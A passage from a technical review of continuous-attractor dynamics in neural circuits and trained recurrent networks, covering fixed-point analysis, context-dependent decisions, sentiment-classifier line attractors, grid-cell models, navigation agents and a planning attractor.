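Ságodi and colleagues list four conditions under which a memory system must lie near a continuous attractor. Its activity must correspond smoothly, and roughly one to one, to the remembered value. The value must drift slowly, and the memory must withstand noise in the activity and small changes in the dynamics. These conditions exclude some mechanisms, such as chains without feedback, which fail the first, but allow a ring with one stable heading, a ring with fifty, or a slow limit cycle. Ságodi and colleagues also say that slow changes in activity during a delay do not necessarily contradict the attractor hypothesis. Without a stated time span and tolerable error, it is hard to see what drift would contradict it.

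For a memory that has to last a few tens of seconds, drift with a time constant of 1,000 seconds or more is too slow to matter. The hypothalamic line attractor in female mice decays much faster, with an average time constant of 111 seconds. Without input, it would keep 88 per cent of its activity over a typical 14-second pause in mating but only 7 per cent over 5 minutes. The next slowest dimension had a time constant of 25 seconds, so 57 per cent of a displacement in that direction would also survive the pause. Because the two time constants differ only about fourfold, "leaky integrator" is a more accurate name than "line attractor".

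Experimenters could make a stricter claim by fixing the delay and the permitted error in advance, then measuring the flow along the proposed attractor. If they start the circuit from the same value many times without informative input, the average movement gives the systematic flow and the spread gives the diffusion. In an approximate attractor, the average movement should depend on the current value, not on how long the circuit has held it. The variance should at first grow in proportion to time, and displacements off the attractor should vanish much faster than the value drifts. The silencing test suggested for the hypothalamic line attractor would also help distinguish this account from storage in synapses.

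Behavioural evidence can also count against the theory. Koyluoglu, Pertzov and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory*, found that people do not forget in the way that persistent-activity networks lose information. This is evidence against the simplest account, in which the brain writes a value directly into such a network and reads it out later. They propose that the brain first encodes the value in a form that resists noise. Their proposal is testable because they derive a limit on how precise recall can be for a given delay and number of items. Without such a limit, an extra encoding stage could easily be made to fit any result.

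## Recurrent networks trained on memory and decision tasks

Artificial recurrent networks are much easier to test for attractors than brain circuits are. Researchers can read every weight, start the network in any state and switch off its inputs. But they don't know in advance how the network works, because a training algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the network's output, and nobody specifies the dynamics that should produce that output.

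### Finding fixed points and slow points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced what became the usual way to work backwards from a trained network to its mechanism. If the network follows dx/dt = F(x), they define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

The quantity q is half the squared speed of the state, so it is zero only at fixed points. A computer starts from a state the network visited during its task, adjusts it step by step to reduce q, and repeats this from many other visited states. Minimising q can find saddle points, which attract activity in some directions and repel it in others, as well as stable fixed points and points that repel activity in every direction. Running the network forwards would reveal only the stable points, and running it backwards would reveal only those that repel in every direction.

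The next step is to approximate the dynamics near each point by the Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes of F, and to calculate its eigenvalues. One of Sussillo and Barak's examples has two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Here q is zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). At the last two points, both eigenvalues are −1, so both points are stable. At the origin, the eigenvalues are +0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. Activity that leaves the origin ends at one of the two stable points, which makes the system a two-choice decision circuit.

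Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units on a memory task. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of signs, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. With stronger input pulses, the network's state passed closer to a saddle, and a strong enough pulse moved it across to the next memory.

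The search can also stop at a minimum where q is small but not zero. The state moves slowly there without coming to rest, which may be enough for a task of limited length. One network of 100 units had to report the average of its last two input pulses, which required it to hold two graded values. It had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points but only two true fixed points. These fixed points governed the drift over about 1,000 seconds, while a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds. Random changes to the weights made the drift worse but left the sheet roughly in place, as the persistent manifold theorem would suggest.

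At a slow point, where q has a minimum but F is not zero, the Jacobian J must have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, because the gradient of q is JᵀF. A line attractor also gives J a zero eigenvalue, but so does an isolated bottleneck that the state only passes through, so the eigenvalue alone cannot distinguish them. A row of slow points, each with a slow direction that points towards the next, is better evidence of a line attractor.

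### What the search can miss

The fixed points depend on the input that the researcher holds constant during the search. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input specifying the frequency. Each input created its own fixed point in the middle of the oscillation. The search cannot detect the oscillation itself, because it is a limit cycle on which the state never slows down enough. In this network, the eigenvalues at the central fixed point happened to predict the frequency well, although the activity stayed far from that point.

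Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that researchers choose the speed threshold for a "slow" point subjectively, and that a linear approximation is valid only in a limited region. They start from a known fixed point, extend its slowest directions into a curved surface, and fit a polynomial to the flow on that surface. For a sine-wave network, their two-variable model contained the limit cycle, with a frequency of 1.92 hertz compared with 1.91 in the full network.

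Pellegrino and Chadwick raise the different problem that a network may do much of its computation before it gets near a fixed point. We learn little about such a network from knowing where its activity would finally settle.

### Choosing which evidence to use

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) is the most influential use of the method. Two monkeys watched moving coloured dots, and a cue told them whether to report the direction of motion or the colour by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require different answers. A common explanation for how the brain does this was that it filters out the irrelevant feature before that feature reaches the prefrontal cortex.

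The recordings did not support early filtering, at least for motion. The researchers combined 388 single-neuron recordings with 1,014 recordings of small groups of neurons, mostly from separate sessions. Strong motion that the monkey had to ignore displaced the population's activity further along the "motion" direction than moderate motion that it had to report. Yet the irrelevant motion hardly affected the choice. Nor did the direction in state space that represented motion, or the one that represented the choice, change much with the context. (The colour results were similar in one monkey and ambiguous in the other.)

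To find a mechanism that could produce this, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour signals and a context signal, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end of the stimulus. With the sensory inputs off, they found a line of fixed points in each context, with a stable point at each end, one for each choice. The two lines lay in different parts of state space, and each existed only in its own context.

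A line attractor explains how the network adds up evidence, but not how it ignores the evidence that is irrelevant in each context. When the network received a brief pulse of motion input, its state initially moved along the line by a similar amount in both contexts. As the state settled back onto the line, it moved further along it in the motion context but returned to where it had started in the colour context.

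Two variables are enough to reproduce this. Let x be the position along the line and y the displacement off it:

dx/dt = ky

dy/dt = −y

As a displacement y₀ dies away, it changes x by ky₀ in total. Suppose that a motion pulse adds ½ to both x and y, that a colour pulse adds ½ to x and subtracts ½ from y, and that the context sets k:

| Context | Pulse | x just after the pulse | x after settling |
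| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion (k = 1) | Motion | ½ | 1 |
| Motion (k = 1) | Colour | ½ | 0 |
| Colour (k = −1) | Motion | ½ | 0 |
| Colour (k = −1) | Colour | ½ | 1 |

The lasting change is the pulse's projection onto (1, k), the selection vector, which is the input direction that a line attractor integrates. Context changes the selection vector without changing the inputs or the line. In a nonlinear network, a steady context signal can change the selection vector by moving units to steeper or flatter parts of their response curves, which changes how strongly they affect one another.

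The network's motion and colour signals lasted as long as the stimulus, while those in the monkeys faded before it ended, possibly because the input weakened once the animal had decided. The line attractor depended on the training. When Mante and colleagues trained a network only on strong evidence without noise, it did not need to integrate for long, and it developed a saddle between two stable points. A third network, trained to become more inclined to respond as time passed, had a single stable point in each context and a curve of slow points that drifted towards it. All three networks used a selection vector, so the selection vector is better supported as part of the mechanism than the line attractor.

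### Later accounts of the choice network

Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in the prefrontal cortex. They report that activity first accumulates along a straight path and later rotates. A line attractor with a selection vector would explain the first phase more easily than the second. The linear models of prefrontal activity mentioned at the start fitted recordings equally well whether context changed the inputs or the recurrent dynamics. A cortical circuit could therefore use a selection vector to ignore irrelevant evidence, but whether the monkeys' cortex does so has not been established.

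Marraffa and colleagues, who include Mante, have since revised the account of the network itself. They studied a 100-unit network on the same task while holding its sensory input constant. With the input off, the slow points lay on a curve leading to a stable fixed point near the state where trials begin. With the input on, the curve had two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. The relevant input moved the unstable point so that the starting state fell in the basin of the correct choice. In one case, the input pushed the state the wrong way along the curve, but the state stayed in the correct basin and still reached the right choice. A one-variable model reproduced the network's trajectories with an error of about 3 per cent.

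The two accounts differ in how the network uses evidence. On a line attractor, early and late evidence count equally, whereas in a system with two basins, the effect of early evidence tends to grow. However, Marraffa and colleagues mainly analysed constant inputs and treated noise as a small disturbance. The original task requires the network to average a strongly fluctuating signal, and their model does not establish how the network does this.

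Pellegrino and Chadwick studied the same kind of task without using fixed points. They calculated how far the network's state at each moment would move if one input were slightly stronger. In the two-variable circuit above, with steady inputs in the motion context, the state is about equally sensitive to motion and colour at first, but after 10 time constants it is 13 times as sensitive to motion as to colour. Their trained network behaved similarly, and its sensitivity to the irrelevant input eventually fell. They call this change warping because it stretches the set of possible states in one direction and compresses it in another. Warping describes the whole trial, including the part before activity settles.

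### Adding up the words in a review

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied fixed-point analysis to a practical language task, classifying reviews as positive or negative. The networks processed each review one word at a time. The researchers trained four types of recurrent network on three sets of reviews and analysed the most accurate network of each type. One type was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose units have gates that control how much of the old state they keep.

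An LSTM trained on Yelp reviews shows the mechanism. After training, two or three dimensions held about 90 per cent of the variance in its activity, far fewer than before. Words such as "great" moved the network's state one way and words such as "bad" moved it the other, while neutral words had little effect. When the researchers started the network from states it had visited and gave it no further input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. They found about 500 approximate fixed points, which formed a line in the direction that the output measured.

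This network updates in steps, so an eigenvalue near 1 preserves information, as an eigenvalue near 0 does in continuous time. A word x that comes k words before the end changes the final state by approximately

Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · Bx)

where B converts the word into a change of state. For each pattern a, ℓ_a determines how much of that change the pattern picks up, λ_a how much survives each step, and r_a the direction in which it appears in the final state. The slowest pattern's ℓ is the selection vector and its r points along the line.

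The slowest pattern lasted about 1,000 words and the next slowest about 100. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, the first pattern keeps 84 per cent of a word's effect and the second only 17 per cent, so the network retains information about the start of a review mainly along the line. The line is only approximate, but reviews are too short for its drift to matter much.

The analysis set the input to zero, although the network always receives words. The average word was almost identical to a zero input, and repeating the analysis with the average word gave the same results.

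A perfect integrator that gives each word a fixed value would ignore word order, so it would misread "not good". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined this with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" reversed the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, which stored the running total. Each modifier also produced activity off the line that changed how much the following words added to the total, then decayed after a few words.

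### Slow rings in networks that remember an angle

Fine-tuning raises the question of whether training finds anything close enough to a continuous attractor to be useful. Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that involve an angle. In one, the network had to track heading by adding up turning speeds. In the other, it had to remember a target's position on a circle and indicate it after a delay. They used simple recurrent networks with three response curves, as well as LSTMs and GRUs, which are a related gated design. For each type, they trained ten networks at each of three sizes, from 64 to 256 units, and added noise to the units' activity during training.

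To analyse a trained network, they ran it without input, selected the slow parts of its trajectories and fitted a closed curve through them. They located fixed points where the flow along the curve changed direction. None of the networks had an exact ring attractor, but all the solutions they examined had a slow manifold that matched the circular variable. Most often this was a ring with alternating stable points and saddles. Less often, activity circulated slowly on a torus around a ring that repelled it. In two networks shown in detail, the largest eigenvalue fluctuated around zero along the ring and was clearly separated from the second largest.

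The networks generally held an angle well for the 256 time steps used in training. After that, the error depended on where the slow flow led. On a ring with n evenly spaced stable points and saddles halfway between them, the average final error is 90/n degrees, which is 15 degrees for six stable points and 4.5 degrees for 20. In the trained networks, too, the final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. On a limit cycle, the stored angle keeps moving, and the error can reach 180 degrees. Testing a network only for as long as it was trained cannot reveal these differences, nor would testing an animal only on the delays it had learned.

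The agreement among these networks partly reflects how Ságodi and colleagues trained and selected them. Noise during training favours solutions that pull activity back to the ring. The output was a weighted sum of the units' activity, which makes it hard to use an angle stored in the phase of an oscillation. The analysis of generalisation included only networks whose error was below about 1 per cent of the target's variance. The result is good evidence that accurate, noise-resistant networks with this kind of output tend to develop slow rings, but it does not show that every network able to remember an angle must have one.

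### Reinforcement learning and supervised learning

In supervised learning, the algorithm compares the network's output with the correct one, while in reinforcement learning the network tries actions and receives rewards. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 250 units with each method, on a simple choice between noisy stimuli and on a context-dependent choice like the monkeys'. For reinforcement learning they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour. They stopped training each network when it reached 95 per cent accuracy.

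Kononov and colleagues then held the stimulus on for longer than in a normal trial to see where the activity settled. The supervised networks almost always settled at a fixed point. The PPO networks often kept oscillating, especially when the evidence was weak, in a pattern the researchers classify as quasi-periodic. In the PPO networks, two stable fixed points represented the final choices, and the groups of units that favoured each choice were roughly equal in size. In the supervised networks, these groups were usually unequal.

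Kononov and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithm is a primary determinant of the dynamics. Their comparison keeps the tasks, the architecture and the final accuracy the same, but the two training methods differ in several ways at once. The supervised networks had an explicit target at every time step, which was to keep "fixating" until the decision. PPO updates depended on randomly sampled actions, and PPO also trained an estimate of future reward. The two methods may also have needed very different numbers of updates to reach 95 per cent accuracy, which would give one of them more opportunity to change the initial dynamics.

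The difference may instead come from the starting weights. When the researchers drew them from a wider range, oscillations became much more common after PPO but hardly changed after supervised learning. Large random weights tend to produce complicated activity before training, so PPO may keep some oscillations that supervised learning removes. In that case, it would be misleading to say that reward leads networks to discover them. A cleaner comparison would start pairs of networks from identical weights, match the number of updates and change one part of the training at a time. For example, the supervised networks could have a target only at the moment of decision.

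It is also unclear whether the networks use the oscillations. This type of network is linear as long as the same units stay active. Kononov and colleagues call an attractor quasi-periodic if the leading pair of complex eigenvalues has a magnitude above 1. A magnitude above 1 shows that activity spirals away from the fixed point, but not whether it ends in quasi-periodic motion, a simple limit cycle or chaos. The spiral may also be too slow to matter in a normal trial. At a magnitude of 1.01, an oscillation takes about 70 steps to double in size. Oscillations were more common in better networks, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has suppressed them to see whether performance falls.

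### Correct answers without a lasting state

A network may also solve a task that seems to require an attractor without forming one. Brownell (2026), in *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks*, trained networks to count. Each network first learned to represent the digits 0 to 9 as ten stable bumps of activity. It then had to move from each digit to the next, and from 9 back to 0, without an external signal to move the bump. The learning was local, meaning each connection changed according to activity available there. In some networks the units formed a ring, and in others a "snake", a folded line whose ends do not meet.

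In trials with a 40-step transition period, scored from the start, the ring networks were always right and the snake networks were right at least 94.5 per cent of the time. But these scores included many brief pulses at the correct digit that faded after the input ended. To exclude the pulses, Brownell had to lengthen the period to 120 steps, ignore the first eight steps, and score only the late part of the trial, when the network was running on its own. Lengthening the period alone was not enough, because an early pulse could still earn a good score. With these changes, the ring networks still scored 100 per cent, and their bumps persisted.

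The snake networks' scores fell to between 84 and 88 per cent. Their errors clustered at breaks in the line, especially at the step from 9 to 0, which requires a jump from one end to the other. A network that failed only this step would score 90 per cent. Giving the networks more time to settle before each move did not raise the best score. Training networks on steps of +1 and −1 together did not work reliably even on the ring, where one direction often came to dominate. The ring models of the compass avoid this problem because they receive separate signals for left and right turns.

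Brownell calls shortcuts the default outcome of local learning in recurrent networks, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small counting task. The stricter scoring also guided an automatic search for settings such as the strength of inhibition, so the networks in the two conditions differed in more than their scoring. And because Brownell designed the ring by hand, its success does not show that learning would produce a ring from random connections. The practical warning still holds, since Mante and colleagues' noise-free network likewise formed no line attractor when its task did not require one.

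### How much different networks have in common

Some of the resemblance between trained networks comes from the task itself. Pellegrino and Chadwick trained a network to remember two angles shown in sequence and report them in the same order. During the delay, the network's possible states formed a torus. They prove that a network storing n angles must have an n-dimensional version of this shape, because each combination of angles needs its own state. Finding a torus in two such networks is therefore poor evidence that they share a mechanism. At recall, the torus stretched along the angle the network was reporting and shrank along the other. This change is more informative, but it does not determine the circuit, since Pellegrino and Chadwick note that different networks can produce the same geometry.

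Networks differ more in their fixed points. Marraffa and colleagues analysed a 256-unit network that another group had trained on many tasks, including remembering an angle. That group had described the network as having a ring attractor, but Marraffa and colleagues found a closed loop with one stable point and one unstable point. Many of the networks trained by Ságodi and colleagues had several stable angles. Both kinds of network can remember an angle over a short delay because the flow around the loop is slow.

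Not all networks that classify text have the simple line attractor found in the sentiment networks. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained networks to identify what a user wants from a short request. The number and type of fixed points varied with the network's parameters and architecture (LSTM or GRU, for example). On a dataset with equal numbers of each kind of request, the final states still formed a separate cluster for each intention, far from the centre of state space and along the output layer's readout directions. On a dataset with unequal numbers, the clusters for rare requests were less distinct.

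This variety limits what researchers can learn about a brain from a trained network. If one network matches some neural recordings, the match is evidence that the brain shares the features found in every network trained on the task, such as the selection vector in the three choice networks. It is much weaker evidence for features that vary between networks, such as the number of stable points on a ring. Researchers therefore need to train many networks, with different architectures and training methods, before treating any one as a model of a circuit.

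## Artificial agents trained to navigate and plan

In most of the tasks above, the experimenter chose the network's input at each step. An agent moving through a maze partly determines its own input, because every move changes what it sees next. This makes it harder to separate the network's own dynamics from those of its surroundings. If a unit fires for one heading or one place, its activity map can look the same whether the unit belongs to an attractor that emerged in training, belongs to one that a designer built in, or only follows the agent's observations.

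### Units that resemble heading and grid cells

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained recurrent networks to output a simulated animal's position from its velocity. Some units developed firing patterns that repeated across the arena. Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained networks to add up turning speed and output heading. Some units became tuned to heading, like the fly's compass neurons, and others to both heading and turning speed, like its shift neurons. The connections between them were offset in the matching direction, as in the copy-and-offset design that theorists had drawn by hand. This wiring is better evidence for a ring attractor than tuning alone, because it includes a mechanism for moving the bump. It does not show that the bump can rest at every heading, and the trained rings that Ságodi and colleagues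 examined had only a limited number of stable angles.

At DeepMind, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM on velocity signals to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. About a quarter of the units in the next layer (129 of 512) developed grid-like maps, but only if the researchers randomly silenced units during training. They then connected this network to a reinforcement-learning agent that had to find goals in mazes. The agent stored its grid-like activity at the goal and compared it with its current activity. Silencing the most grid-like units in the stored activity impaired navigation more than silencing random units did.

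The lesion shows that the agent used the code, but not that an attractor produced it. The units in the grid-like layer were not connected to each other, so the layer could only read out a state held by the LSTM. Grid-like maps do not require recurrence. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, also found grid-like behaviour in feedforward networks, which hold no state, after training on non-spatial tasks.

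Selecting units for their grid-like maps may also pick out the wrong ones. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not grid cells* (2023) applied a version of the invariance test to a trained network by looking for units whose joint activity kept the shape of a torus across environments. These units mostly had striped maps, and removing them damaged path integration, but removing the units with the most grid-like maps did not.

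### The dispute over grid cells

If training on path integration reliably produced grid cells, that would help explain why brains have them. Researchers disagree about how much of the result comes from the task and how much from the choice of network output.

In the most influential models, the network has to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells through a linear readout. Each of these cells has a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression, a shape obtained by subtracting a broad Gaussian from a narrow one. If the two have equal volume and widths σ₁ and σ₂, the strength of ripples with spatial frequency k in the target activity is proportional to

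[e^(−σ₁²k²/2) − e^(−σ₂²k²/2)]²

The strength of the component at wavenumber k is zero at k = 0, rises to a peak and falls again. When the two Gaussians in each place cell's tuning curve have widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the peak is at a wavelength of 78 centimetres. A network with few dimensions available does best by representing ripples near that wavelength. If its units cannot have negative firing rates, three ripples 120 degrees apart combine into a triangular lattice, here with a spacing of about 91 centimetres. Halving both widths halves the spacing. With plain Gaussian place cells, the strongest component is at k = 0, so no particular wavelength is favoured.

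Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Nearly all learned to path integrate, but only about 10 per cent developed grid-like units, even counting networks with a single such unit. They concluded that the grids came from specific modelling choices, above all the readout, rather than from path integration itself.

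Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that their theory had already specified when grids should appear, and that grids appeared in those cases and no others. On this view, the 10 per cent figure mostly reflects the settings that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. For example, if only one in ten of the readouts in a sweep has a spectrum with the right peak, the theory predicts grids in about 10 per cent of the networks.

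The two positions are compatible as descriptions of the simulations but differ over whether the required settings are plausible for a brain. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the exchange, including two further rebuttals by Schaeffer and colleagues. Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the need for tuned parameters a decisive objection, since a brain could use those parameters. They see the shape of the place cells as a more serious problem, because plain Gaussians fit hippocampal recordings better, and many of the more realistic choices produce no grids.

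Dorrell and Whittington also distinguish path integration from the efficient coding of position. If a cell fires at several unrelated places, knowing that it is active and that the animal has stepped north does not determine which cell should fire next. If all the cells in a module share one lattice and differ only in phase, the active cell and the step determine the next cell wherever the animal is. Path integration therefore favours shifted copies of the same lattice, which an efficient code for position alone does not require. In models that reproduce the subtracted-Gaussian place cells without path integrating, the grids fall into two groups with orientations 30 degrees apart, a pattern absent from recordings, and adding path integration aligns them.

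Later models avoid the disputed readout. Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others (2023) trained networks without place-cell targets and obtained several grid modules. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) adds a normalisation step to the recurrent network to enforce isometry, so that equal movements in space cause equal movements in state space. This produces grid-like units without an extra training objective. In Dorrell and Whittington's synthesis, several aligned modules result from combining path integration, a code that a nonlinear decoder can read accurately, and biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates.

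This makes Sorscher and colleagues' original readout hard to defend as an account of the brain, but supports the broader idea that path integration helps shape grid cells. The mechanism remains poorly explained. Brains have cells tuned to both grid position and direction, which attractor models use to shift the activity pattern. Dorrell and Whittington list these cells among the unsolved puzzles for models that derive grids from an objective. A trained network can therefore reproduce the firing maps of grid cells without reproducing the circuit that shifts their activity.

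### The hidden states of a maze agent

Path integrators receive velocity directly. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained an agent on a harder task, moving through random 10-by-10 mazes while seeing only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start with its hidden state intact, so it could use what it had learned about the maze on the next attempt. Training favoured agents whose last successful path was short. In 10,000 new mazes, the trained agent reached the goal 96 per cent of the time.

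Li and Liu converted each path into a small grey-scale image and looked for weighted sums of the hidden units that correlated with weighted sums of the image's pixels. The ten best pairs all had correlations above 0.8. This shows that the hidden state carries detailed information about the route, as one would expect of an agent that remembers a maze.

The interventions were more informative. Normally, the agent took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When researchers gave it hidden states recorded along the best path, it took about 50. It still took about 50 when they kept only the dimensions most correlated with the path and randomised the rest, but about 250 when they randomised those dimensions instead. The useful information was therefore in the path-related dimensions. But 250 steps is the agent's ordinary performance, so the return to 250 shows that the injected memory stopped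 helping, not that the agent lost its ability to navigate.

The claim that the agent has an attractor is weaker. Li and Liu describe the combined state of the agent and the maze as a limit cycle, because both repeat as the agent travels from start to goal again and again. The experimenter's reset closes this loop by returning the agent to the start. Set against the four attractor tests, the experiments look like this:

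| Test | What Li and Liu did | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Localization | Projected hidden states onto their main dimensions | Rings and smooth curves |
| Return | Displaced the state slightly while observations continued | Displacements usually shrank |
| Invariance | Replayed one sequence of observations from random starting states | The same loop, among the runs they kept |
| Isometry | No direct test | Linear correlations between hidden states and path images |

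The return was also slow. Li and Liu plot the rates at which small displacements changed, and the commonest rate was about −0.004 per step, at which a displacement takes 250 steps to shrink to 37 per cent. In an untrained network it was about +0.028, so displacements grew. (Their text instead gives −0.1 to −0.4 as typical of mature cycles, which would mean a return within about 3 to 10 steps.)

In the replay experiment, the replayed observations are still an input that singles out particular states. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella's contracting networks would also converge to a loop when driven by a repeating sequence. Li and Liu also kept only the runs in which the agent's actions matched the original route, which favours agreement. A better test would be to give the agent a constant, uninformative observation midway through a maze. If an attractor holds the agent's memory of the route, that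 memory should survive the blank period.

### What a built-in ring changes

Some designers supply the spatial code themselves. In *EDEN*, Walczak, Aalishah and colleagues (2025) calculated ideal grid-cell activity from a formula, trained an LSTM to reproduce it from vision and movement, and used the code as input to a navigation policy. Policies with grid-like input reached the goal in more than 94 per cent of trials on floor plans where a wall blocked the direct route. In one of the two simulators, a policy that received plain coordinates never succeeded on these plans. These results are evidence that a grid-like code can make a policy easier to learn. They don't show whether the LSTM holds a position by itself, because visual landmarks kept correcting it.

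Rajyaguru, Tajne and colleagues (2026), in *RingNav*, built the memory itself into a heading estimator for very small robots. A network with 10,600 trainable parameters compares two successive camera images and estimates the turn δ between them. The heading ψ is stored as a point on a circle, s = (cos ψ, sin ψ), and each new estimate rotates it:

s_new = R(δ)s / |R(δ)s|

R(δ) rotates the point by the angle δ, and the division returns it to radius 1. No part of this update is learned. If δ is zero, every heading is a fixed point, and any displacement off the circle disappears in one step. The memory is therefore an exact ring attractor, and it needs no fine-tuning because software applies the rotation.

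The researchers compared this design with four others of similar size. The table gives the average error in each estimated turn and the error that accumulated over four seconds, on a set of simulated flights:

| Version | Stored state | Update | Turn error | Error after 4 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PairGRU | Learned | Learned | 0.810° | 20.6° |
| learned-S¹ | Circle | Learned | 0.636° | 19.6° |
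| exact-S¹ | Circle | Fixed rotation | 0.641° | 19.7° |
| skew-S¹ | Circle | Fixed rotation, reversible turns | 0.607° | 17.9° |
| RingNav | Circle | As above, with extra training terms | 0.589° | 17.6° |

Storing the heading on a circle accounts for most of the improvement in turn error. Replacing the learned update with an exact rotation made almost no difference. Making the turn estimates reversible, so that swapping two images exactly reverses the estimated turn, reduced accumulated error more than any other single change.

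An exact rotation matters much more over long periods. Rajyaguru and colleagues compared different memories without the camera by giving them all the same sequence of turns. After 1,000 updates, a learned recurrent memory was wrong by 36 degrees and a simpler learned memory by 72, while random guessing would average 90. The fixed rotation was wrong by 0.00003 degrees after 1,000 updates and by 0.0005 degrees after 100,000.

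RingNav's remaining error thus comes almost entirely from its turn estimates. Four seconds of these flights contain 40 turns. If the errors in the turn estimates were independent, they would add up to about 4 degrees. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 24. The actual error is 17.6 degrees, so the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction for seconds at a time. These errors push the state along the ring, so an attractor cannot correct them.

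In one test, the researchers froze the camera image while the robot kept turning. Two identical images always give a turn of zero, so RingNav's stored heading stayed still and became wrong by 41 degrees, and the error persisted after the image unfroze. The same property helped when the robot was stationary, since the three versions without reversible turns accumulated 2 to 3 degrees of false rotation. Unlike the fly's compass, RingNav has no landmarks to correct such errors. Several larger systems are also more accurate on the simulated flights, with errors of 4 to 7 degrees after four seconds. RingNav's advantage is that it fits in half a megabyte of memory on a tiny drone's processor.

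### Planning by settling into a path

Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, propose a network whose stable states are whole routes, whereas a ring attractor holds one heading at a time. They start from recordings in mice and monkeys in which separate groups of prefrontal neurons simultaneously represented successive steps of a planned sequence.

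In their model, the spacetime attractor, each unit stands for being at location i after δ moves. A unit for "the kitchen in three moves" excites the units for neighbouring rooms in two moves and in four, and units for different rooms at the same moment inhibit one another. Let A_ij be 1 if the agent can move from j to i and 0 otherwise, and let R_δi be the reward for being at i after δ moves. The fixed points satisfy

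r_δi ∝ e^(βR_δi) × (Σ_j A_ij r_(δ−1,j)) × (Σ_k A_ki r_(δ+1,k))

where β sets how much reward counts. A location is active at step δ only if it is rewarding enough, reachable from where the plan is one move earlier, and connected to where the plan is one move later. The current location enters as a strong input at δ = 0. After each move, the whole pattern shifts one step towards the present.

A simple case shows how the network chooses. Suppose two routes from start to goal share no locations in between, and both take exactly the number of moves available. Let L_δ be the logarithm of the ratio between the activity for the first route and the activity for the second at step δ. The model's equations then reduce to

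τ dL_δ/dt = −L_δ + L_(δ−1) + L_(δ+1)

with L equal to zero at the shared start and goal. Each step's preference leaks away, while the preferences of the neighbouring steps sustain it. With only one location between start and goal, any preference fades and both options stay active. With two, it neither grows nor fades. With three, it grows 2.7-fold every 2.4τ until one route is silent. For longer routes, the network is therefore a winner-take-all circuit, like those for simple choices, except that the competitors are whole routes.

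When routes are equally good, noise determines which one the network chooses, and in simulations it chose each about equally often. When one route was shorter, the network reliably settled on it, unless it started close enough to the plan for the longer route to settle there instead. The design is most useful when rewards move. A method that learns one value for each location cannot intercept a moving goal, because whether a location is worth visiting changes over time. The spacetime attractor can plan for these changes and intercept the goal because it has separate inputs for each future moment.

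These attractors depend on their input. When Jensen and colleagues removed the reward signal after the network had settled, the plan gave way to diffuse activity around the agent's location. The network computes a plan but needs the reward signal to maintain it, so it does not store the plan autonomously by Khona and Fiete's criterion, which allows only inputs that favour none of the candidate states.

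### Do trained planners find the same solution?

Jensen and colleagues then trained ordinary recurrent networks of 800 units to choose the best next move in 4-by-4 mazes where rewards differed between locations and changed at every moment. The networks were trained only on the next move, with penalties for high firing rates and large weights. In five networks, a linear decoder could read out the location planned for each future step, even when the agent started from a location left out of the decoder's training. A decoder trained at one moment to predict the location two moves ahead also worked at other moments, as expected if the plan shifts towards the present.

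The network's weights also matched the maze's possible moves. The researchers found the directions in state space that represented each location at each step and measured how strongly the weights connected them. Between successive steps, these connection strengths correlated at 0.91 with the map of possible moves in the same maze and at 0.72 with the maps of other mazes. The correlation with other mazes is probably high because different mazes on the same small grid allow many of the same moves, so the difference between the two correlations is more informative than the 0.91 alone.

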